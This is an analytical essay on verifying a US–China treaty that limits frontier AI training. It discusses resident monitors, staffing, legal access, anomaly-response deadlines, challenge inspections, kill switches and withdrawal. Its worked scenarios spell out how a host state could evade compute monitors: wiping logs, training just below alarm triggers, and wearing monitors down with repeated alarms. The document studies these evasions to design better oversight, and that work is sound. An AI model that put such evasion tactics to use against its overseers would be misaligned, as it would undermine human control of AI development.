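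Better security would weaken the argument over time. The United Nations brief notes that hardware for verification overlaps heavily with what developers need to protect their models from theft. A treaty that paid for such hardware would close many of the spies' other routes, leaving the inspector's terminal as one of the easiest remaining. However, AI Frontiers expects that keeping states out would be enormously difficult even after companies fixed the obvious holes. If that prediction is wrong, the parties will want to narrow the inspectors' access, so the treaty should schedule a review every couple of years.

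Internal messages deserve particular caution because they would show a foreign government which employees were unhappy, in debt or worried about relatives abroad. AI Frontiers itself mentions that Chinese nationals at American laboratories could face bribery or coercion, and the inspectors it proposes would be reading those employees' messages, so whole-lab inspection could make ordinary spying easier. It would be safer for inspectors to start with the largest computing jobs and open messages only when something in those jobs needed explaining.

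MIRI's draft requires technical staff to protect commercial and state secrets, but it also requires that Washington and Beijing receive everything unfiltered. Read literally, that rule could send an American company's training code to the Chinese government. The confidentiality rules would still protect the company against everyone else. If drafters want stronger protection, they should let both governments' experts read the code in a closed room and send home only their conclusions.

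### How many people a post needs

A week has 168 hours. If each monitor works 40 of them, keeping one position filled around the clock takes

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people.

That leaves out holidays, illness and training. If these take eight weeks a year, each monitor works 44 weeks out of 52, and the number needed rises to 4.2 × 52 ÷ 44, or about five. The six Chinese engineers in Texas could keep one person on duty at all times, with one to spare, but they would be too few to keep two on duty, as the Americans did when they patrolled the fence at Votkinsk in pairs.

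Staffing two positions at each of 20 sites would take about 200 people. The other country would need another 200 if it had as many sites to watch. Neither figure includes interpreters, managers or cooks.

Longer shifts would reduce the number of monitors living abroad, so the host would have fewer foreigners to house and escort. A monitor could work 12 hours a day for six weeks and then spend six weeks at home, averaging 42 hours a week over the year. Each position would then need four people, with only two at the site at any time. However, monitors may become less attentive near the end of a 12-hour shift, especially at a quiet post such as a loading dock.

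### Who would take the job

Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fairly few other potential employers, but AI companies would be eager to hire a good AI inspector.

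Governments could afford to match the salaries. Two hundred monitors at $3 million each would cost $600 million a year. If each of the 20 sites had 100,000 H100s, the chips alone would have cost about $62 billion at 2025 prices, roughly a hundred times the annual salary bill. Civil-service pay scales are more likely to be the obstacle, since few ministries can pay an inspector many times the minister's salary.

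Most of the posts don't need such people. A good data-centre technician can check seals, count racks and trace cables, and a network engineer can test whether the slow links are still slow. The expensive specialists would review training code, investigate odd results from the instruments and work in laboratories. If 20 of the 200 monitors earned $3 million and the rest $130,000, their pay would total about $83 million.

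A strict treaty might free up AI researchers to work as monitors. Under MIRI's draft, many of them would lose their jobs. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Monitoring could do the same for former AI researchers. Under an agreement that let companies keep training models, such as Plan A, recruiters would have to compete with those companies for staff.

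The monitors best qualified to recognise a violation would also be the best spies, so hosts will be tempted to reject them. A leading researcher who glimpses a new training method on a screen may understand it within a minute, while a technician probably won't. The sending state should use specialists where the rule requires judgement and technicians everywhere else.

Departing monitors present a related risk, because an AI company might hire one partly for what she saw at its foreign rival. Banning monitors from working for AI companies for a year or two after the posting would help, if the government kept paying them during the ban. The OPCW makes inspectors leave after seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that this drives away expertise, which suggests not adding a short limit on total service.

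### Growing too close to the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to keep resident inspectors both knowledgeable and independent for more than four decades. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), residents are the agency's main on-site presence and the first to evaluate an incident. The agency seems less willing to lose them than any other part of the system. Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (2026) reported on a proposal to cut the NRC's annual inspection hours by 40 percent, but officials said the cuts would not affect residents.

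An inspector who sees the same people every day may start to believe them too easily. Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the NRC, told Nilsen that the Fukushima disaster followed years of collusion between the government and the plant's operator, including self-inspections that overlooked safety problems. The whole system failed, and resident inspectors alone would not have prevented the disaster.

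Moving monitors regularly helps keep them objective, but it can make it harder to maintain an experienced staff. In the 1990s the NRC's policy was to relocate residents after five years. NRC (1997) figures showed that departures from the programme had risen in each of the previous four years, that the remaining staff had become less experienced, and that the agency couldn't train replacements fast enough. The staff had to weigh objectivity against continuity. Recruitment still needs attention, and the NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025) sets formal indicators to track it.

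Current NRC policy relies heavily on supervision. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* sets no limit on an inspector's total time in the job or number of postings, as long as her performance is acceptable. Instead, residents must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Managers talk to residents several times a week, watch each one at work at least once a year if practicable, and assess their objectivity in the annual review. Managers look at whether the inspector checks the company's information independently and how company staff respond to her questions.

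An AI treaty could copy most of this with little staff time. A week at another site for each of 200 monitors would take the working time of between four and five people. Monitors should probably rotate faster than the NRC's residents, because a long posting would give the host's intelligence service years to befriend, bribe or blackmail someone living far from home. They can't rotate too fast, since a resident needs months to learn what normal operation looks like. With two-year postings and staggered start dates, a team of ten would get a new member about every ten weeks and would never lose all its experience at once.

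The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from antagonism as well as partiality, and tells inspectors not to keep running tallies of minor problems. A Chinese monitor in Texas may be less likely than an American inspector to side with the company, but her government might reward her for finding fault. If monitors turned every late form into a diplomatic complaint, the host would soon stop taking their complaints seriously. Monitors should report trivial errors to the site's manager first, and to the two governments only if he fails to correct them.

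### Visas, immunity and expulsion

A host can weaken a post by delaying visas. The treaty should require the host to accept or reject each name within a fixed time, and to give each accepted monitor a visa that lasts for the whole posting and allows repeated entry. The INF Treaty let each country propose 200 people for 30 places, so a few rejections did little harm. At the same ratio, 200 places for AI monitors would need a list of more than 1,300 names, which may be more qualified people than either government could spare. A yearly limit on rejections would make a shorter list workable. For challenge inspections, MIRI's draft has the technical staff keep lists of inspectors whom both sides have already approved.

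Monitors also need immunity from arrest and prosecution. Without it, an American who photographed cables in Inner Mongolia might face charges under China's counter-espionage law, which since 2023 has broadly covered documents and data related to national security. Chinese monitors in Texas would have similar worries about American law. The usual model is the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects diplomats from arrest and criminal trial unless their own government waives their immunity.

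Because monitors have immunity, the host can't imprison one who steals secrets. It can only send her home, where her government may approve of the theft. The host therefore has to rely more on preventing theft than on punishing it.

Under the Vienna Convention, a host may expel a diplomat at any time without giving a reason. An AI treaty needs a similar right, since no government will keep someone it believes to be a spy. But expelling a monitor should not eliminate the post. The sending state could name a replacement from the approved list, and the host would have to admit that person within days. The rest of the team would stay on duty.

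American law also restricts what the host's own companies can share with monitors. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign person in the United States needs an export licence, as if it had shipped the technology abroad. An American company that let Chinese monitors read its code could break the law by obeying the treaty, unless Congress or the Commerce Department made an exception.

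### Sites that governments don't own

Private companies own most large American data centres, and would continue to own them under MIRI's draft. A treaty between governments doesn't by itself give a Chinese engineer the right to enter a company's building. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches of business premises as well as homes.

Chemical plants raised the same problem in the 1990s. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends international inspectors to private factories, and Congress set the rules for inspecting American plants in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The government first asks for the owner's consent, which the owner can refuse without giving a reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can ask a judge for an administrative warrant. It must show that the treaty covers the plant and that the inspection follows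 the rules, but it doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection without consent, it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

The Act also protects trade secrets. It exempts companies' confidential information from freedom-of-information requests and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Owners can sue the US government if they wrongly lose property or secrets because of an inspection.

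This is a good starting point for AI, though some of it would fit badly. MIRI's draft requires access within 24 hours of an approved challenge inspection. If China's suspicion came from an intercepted message or a spy, the US government might have to describe that evidence to a judge before the deadline, and China would be reluctant to supply it. A company whose training method turned up in a Chinese model would also struggle to get compensation, because it would be hard to prove that a monitor had leaked the method. Chinese researchers might have found it themselves, or hackers might have stolen it. The Act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. China would surely want the same exception, and either country could then use it to block inspections of the most important sites.

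The larger difference is that chemical inspectors leave after a few days. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and so owed the farmers compensation. A resident monitor would be there every hour of the year. But the court also said that the government can make access for inspectors a condition of a permit. Congress could therefore require a licence to operate a large AI cluster, as it does for nuclear plants, and make hosting monitors a condition of the licence.

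Owners would probably challenge such a law in court, which could delay Chinese monitors in Texas while American monitors were already working in Inner Mongolia. Beijing might see the delay as bad faith. MIRI's draft gives the parties only 120 days to bring their clusters into declared facilities, and an American property case can easily last years, so Congress should pass the licensing law before the treaty takes effect.

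## Handling anomalies, refusals and withdrawal

A monitor will eventually see something she can't explain. The cause will usually be a broken sensor or a late form, but the parties still need to agree in advance what she does next and how long the host may take to answer. A host that can delay its answers can finish an illegal training run in the meantime.

### Turning a power reading into a deadline

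Suppose the six Americans in Inner Mongolia watch a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Its owner is allowed to run finished models but not train new ones, and nobody has yet fitted slow cables to enforce this. At 2 a.m. one January night, the power meters show 3 megawatts more than the declared jobs should need.

The monitors can work out how bad this might be. If a chip answering customers' questions at a quiet hour draws 400 watts instead of its full 700, switching 10,000 chips to training would add 3 megawatts. At an effective 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, those chips would reach MIRI's ban on new training runs in

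10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10⁵ seconds,

or about 56 hours. They would reach MIRI's lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, for further training of existing models, in 5.6 hours, and low-precision arithmetic could halve that to 2.8. Somebody therefore has to explain those chips or switch them off within 2.8 hours.

The time limits in this table are invented, but they fit that deadline.

| Step | Time allowed | Total since the rise began |
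|---|---|---|
| Monitors notice the rise and question the host | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Host answers and shows its records | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Monitors and host check the halls together | 1 hour | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Host powers off any chips still unexplained | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Specialists carry out a challenge inspection | 4 days, including travel | about 4 days |
| A consultative commission of both governments tries to settle the dispute | 10 days | about 14 days |
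| The other party may suspend some of its own obligations or respond more strongly | no limit | from day 14 |

After two hours, the 10,000 chips could have performed at most 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is under the lower limit. Once the chips are shut down, the later steps can take days. Without the shutdown, all the steps would have to fit within the breakout time of 2.8 hours, which is too short for a commission of diplomats to resolve the matter.

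Even this procedure is too slow if the owner uses the whole site. All 100,000 chips could pass the lower limit in 17 minutes, before the host had to answer the first question. Only slow cables or a similar restriction could deal with that case.

### An innocent ending and a guilty one

In the innocent version, the site's engineer finds the cause within half an hour. A failed temperature sensor has switched on the backup chillers, although it is 20 degrees below zero outside. The monitors check the meters and see that power to the racks hasn't changed, while the cooling circuit is drawing 3 megawatts more. Both sides sign a short note, and the chips keep running. The note is worth keeping because the same failure every Tuesday night would look suspicious.

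In the version where the host is cheating, the shift manager says that a customer has sent a large batch of questions, but he can't produce the records. When the monitors walk to the hall that is drawing the extra power, they find the door locked for a fire-safety test. At 3:45 they ask for a shutdown. The hall shuts down at 4:20, twenty minutes late. Specialists arrive the next day and find that somebody has wiped the logs from two o'clock onwards. They also find a partly trained model on a storage server.

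Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that discovers an illegal training run must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical staff's approval. If Beijing reports that the company acted alone and hands over the files, the commission can probably settle the case with a penalty and closer monitoring. That would be a useful way to end the dispute even if Washington doesn't entirely believe Beijing's account. If Beijing denies that the model exists, the last row of the table applies.

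The shutdown doesn't erase the saved model, so its owner could resume training on another night. Fourteen two-hour sessions would add up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Monitors should therefore keep a running total of unexplained computing across incidents.

### False alarms and bad faith

Most shutdowns would happen at sites that had not cheated. Suppose the parties monitor 20 sites and each site has one puzzling reading a week, for a total of 1,040 a year. If the joint check resolves 99 percent of the readings with innocent causes, sites that have not cheated will still have to switch off chips about ten times a year. If cheating happens once in five years, there will be about 50 of these mistaken shutdowns for each case of cheating.

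Officials should treat a shutdown as routine. The cost is bearable, and a fund paid for by both governments could reimburse the owner. If a chip-hour rents for $2, switching off 10,000 chips for a day costs the owner $480,000.

A government might also raise alarms it doesn't believe. It could time one to interrupt a rival company's product launch, or use one to get its specialists into a data hall they want to see. One remedy is to make the accuser take a matching loss. If Chinese monitors caused a shutdown of 1 percent of America's monitored chips, China would switch off 1 percent of its own until the dispute ended. A percentage is fairer than a fixed number, since the country with more chips could more easily do without 10,000 of them. The commission could also review the record of any party whose alarms repeatedly led to no confirmed violation.

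A host could also act in bad faith by raising and lowering the power slightly every night until a team of six monitors was too worn out to keep asking why. If one site produces far more alarms than similar sites, the parties should fit slow cables there without waiting to prove a violation.

### Why nobody has demanded a chemical challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another party's territory, and the inspected party has no right to refuse. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. No party has ever used this right, though it is much stronger than the one in MIRI's draft, which lets either the United States or China block an inspection.

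Syria was the obvious case for a challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and in 2020 investigators from the convention's implementing organisation found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Governments relied on special fact-finding missions instead. Russia was protecting Syria, which fits Andersson Sundén and colleagues' observation that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful patron.

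A government has other reasons not to request an inspection. It may have to expose a secret source to explain where inspectors should look. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared. The suspect may also demand an inspection in return. All of this would apply between the United States and China, each of which can punish an accuser without a patron's help.

The Uppsala remedy is to let unusual computing patterns trigger the inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. Resident monitors already partly avoid the need for accusations, because they can ask about last night's power use as a routine part of their job, while a formal challenge after years of silence would be an international incident. An automatic trigger would help most at the step from the joint check to the challenge inspection, which a minister might otherwise decide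 not to request because the timing was bad.

Setting the trigger is difficult, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that for later work. If the trigger is too sensitive, inspectors will spend their time on equipment faults such as broken chillers. If the host knows that the trigger fires at 3 megawatts, it can avoid setting it off by training on 9,000 chips instead of 10,000, and still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 62 hours instead of 56. Some inspections should therefore be random. A trigger also can't force the host to let inspectors in, so refusing them entry should automatically lead to a shutdown.

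Drafters could fix the veto separately by copying the chemical weapons rule, so that an inspection would go ahead unless the Council agreed to stop it. Neither Washington nor Beijing alone could then block an inspection of its facilities.

### When both sides shut the monitors out

Under reciprocal hosting, if one government bars the other's monitors, the obvious response is to bar its monitors in return. This may work well as a threat but less well if carried out.

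Suppose China is cheating and locks the American monitors out. If Washington responds by sending the Chinese monitors home from Texas, Beijing loses some reassurance but gets the unmonitored time it wanted. If China isn't cheating and is only angry about something else, the result may be worse, because both governments are following the rules but can no longer verify that the other is. Each then has to plan for the possibility that the other has started a large training run.

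New START shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to end the arrangement. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), the pandemic halted the treaty's inspections in 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further in 2022, leaving Washington and Moscow to rely largely on their own intelligence. In August 2022, Washington wanted to resume inspections, but Russia barred the American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions on flights and visas would keep its own inspectors from reaching American bases.

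Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, but said it would keep to the limits on warheads and missiles. In response, the United States stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly figures on its nuclear forces in March. In June it stopped most notifications about the movement and status of its missiles, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. American officials said they would reverse these measures if Russia returned to compliance, which it never did. Both governments kept notifying each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

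When the treaty expired in February 2026, nothing replaced it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. As those six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two were not holding talks. In October the Kremlin's spokesman called the situation extremely dangerous (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ*).

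On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they also set no timetable, and that Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply.

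Disputes over other issues did much of the damage to arms control talks. The United States broke off strategic talks with Russia because of the war in Ukraine. China met with the United States once on nuclear arms control, in November 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. An AI treaty can't prevent such disputes, but it can exempt monitors' visas and flights from sanctions and require the consultative commission to meet within days of a request, even when relations are bad.

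It would also be better to retaliate by some means other than restricting the other side's monitors. If China barred American monitors, the United States could stop chip sales to China or block Chinese AI services, while letting the Chinese monitors in Texas keep working. That would hurt China but still let it see that America wasn't racing ahead.

The objection is political. Members of Congress would ask why Chinese engineers were still in a Texas data centre when Americans couldn't get into one in Inner Mongolia, and "because we want them to see that we're behaving" would be a weak answer to give voters. A matching exclusion should never be the first response, but a treaty could allow one as a later step, for example after two weeks, and require the post to reopen as soon as the other one did.

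### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

Monitoring in Iran failed in stages. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted much closer inspection than the IAEA normally carries out. In February 2021 it withdrew most of the extra access. The agency's cameras continued recording, but Iran kept the footage. Later that year the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that he was losing "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what Iran had and where it was (the research organisation Crisis Group reproduces his warning).

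Western governments dropped a planned rebuke of Iran in September 2021 after it agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. This was a reasonable trade, since some monitoring was better than none, but it also meant that Iran could withdraw a lot of access, give a little back and avoid a penalty. When the IAEA's board did pass a rebuke in June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras.

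In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By November, inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would get into the enrichment plants under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Pandey, 2026), but Iran didn't let them in.

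In September the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the move and both have vetoes. The Council imposed a series of sanctions after a similar report in 2006.

The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, which dates from 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the agency's November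 2026 meeting. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency couldn't demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear* (2026)).

An AI agreement would recover even less well from such a gap. If monitors lost access to a site for 30 days, they could recount the chips within a week or two of returning, but they couldn't find out what the chips had computed. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents might do 130 times as much computation as MIRI's limit allows. Inspectors may eventually find and weigh the missing uranium, but they could never be sure they had found every copy of a model.

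Iran also argues that if a rival may bomb a site, telling inspectors what is in it helps the rival choose targets. Any host might make the same argument. Iran's nuclear chief gave the threat of attack as the reason for building underground. Western governments reply that inspections are a legal duty and that nothing technical prevents them. The dispute matters for AI because several proposals rely on each party's ability to destroy or disable the other's data centres.

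### Powering off unwatched chips

Russia lost very little by barring American inspectors in 2022. An AI treaty can make exclusion expensive by adopting the rule in MIRI's draft that chips must be off when nobody can verify their use. At $2 per chip-hour, a host that shut the monitors out of a site with 100,000 chips would lose $4.8 million a day. If it did switch the chips off, it also could not use them to cheat while the monitors were gone.

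Once the host has sent the monitors away, someone still has to check that the site has shut down. Satellites could probably detect whether a site that normally draws 100 megawatts had shut down, but they would be much less likely to detect 1,000 chips still running, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. The treaty could let the departing monitors seal the main electrical breakers and leave cameras running. If the host then broke the seals, it could no longer claim that the dispute was only about visas.

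Scher and colleagues also suggest on-chip mechanisms that would let the Executive Council disable the chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. If the Council has to be unanimous, the suspected state can block this too. Expiring permits would avoid the need for a vote, because each chip would stop unless it received a new code from both governments every week. But that would depend on hardware that a state can't defeat, which is probably years away. It would also let either government halt the other's AI industry by withholding a code.

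### Kill switches and data centres abroad

Plan A would deliberately give the two rivals that power. If the deal broke down, they would destroy the computing capacity built since it began. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. One is to put a kill switch that the rival controls in each new data centre. The other is to build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed and, the planners hope, without starting a world war.

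In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo explains why a slowdown needs such drastic insurance. The world's computing capacity would keep growing during the deal. If the parties went back to racing, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much of it as when they stopped. With ten times the computing capacity, work that would have taken ten months might take one. Destroying the new data centres would return both sides roughly to where they began.

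The logic is sound. If an agreement lets chips accumulate, a party could build up a large stock and then leave. MIRI's draft addresses this weakness more gently, by allowing the Executive Council to cap annual chip production.

In the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A has a lot of detail about destruction and almost none about settling disputes before that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. American regulators think this is dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue, threaten each other and eventually agree on a ban. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Steps with time limits would answer part of this objection, but they work best when the parties disagree about a fact, such as why a power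 meter jumped, and can't settle whether continual learning is too dangerous to allow.

The critic also points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear alarm, because radar can detect missiles in flight and each side knows that the other can detect them. With AI, the warning of a dangerous advance might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A numerical limit on training would give the parties a clearer signal, but Plan A limits capability, which is harder to measure.

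The hardest objection is that a government could use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, the critic suggests, China might gain by destroying both countries' data centres. An unstable president might use the switch in a crisis over Taiwan. Hackers who stole Beijing's codes could use it too. The damage from a mistake would grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI.

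Data centres abroad would be harder to destroy by accident, but they need willing hosts. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026) quotes one sceptic, Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres that would be a soft target for the United States. Thezvi thinks this wouldn't be especially hard if the economics worked. Canada might agree for the money, but an American strike on Canadian soil would still be an attack on an ally. Mongolia lies between China and Russia, so China might seize the American chips there instead of destroying them, and end up with more computing power than before.

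A switch that cut the power would be safer than one that destroyed the chips, because the parties could undo a mistake. It could require a warning to the other capital and a delay of an hour or two, if slow cables kept the chips from doing much harm in the meantime. Cutting the power wouldn't restore the earlier balance for good, because an owner with enough time could probably bypass the switch. But it might give the parties a few weeks to repair the agreement, and they are much more likely to accept a power switch than explosives.

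### Leaving the agreement

A party may also leave openly. Treaties usually require notice, such as six months under the INF Treaty and three months under New START and the NPT, but governments don't always wait that long. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT ten days later. It said it owed only one day's notice because it had given the rest of the three months in 1993. When the United States gave notice under the INF Treaty in February 2019, it and Russia both announced within about a day that they were suspending their obligations.

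In an AI treaty, a notice period is useful only if the rules stay in force and the monitors stay on site until it ends. A large site that switched to training on the day its government gave notice could pass MIRI's limit by that evening. The treaty should therefore require the departing party to keep existing restrictions on its chips and let the monitors stay for the whole period. If it sends the monitors home early, the other parties should treat that as a violation and respond at once.

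The notice period should also be long enough for the other side to catch up. Suppose the United States had closed its frontier training sites and would need eight months to reassemble the staff and reconnect the chips. If China could withdraw on three months' notice, it would have a five-month head start. American officials would know this from the beginning and would be tempted to keep a secret team ready, which is the sort of thing the monitors are there to rule out.
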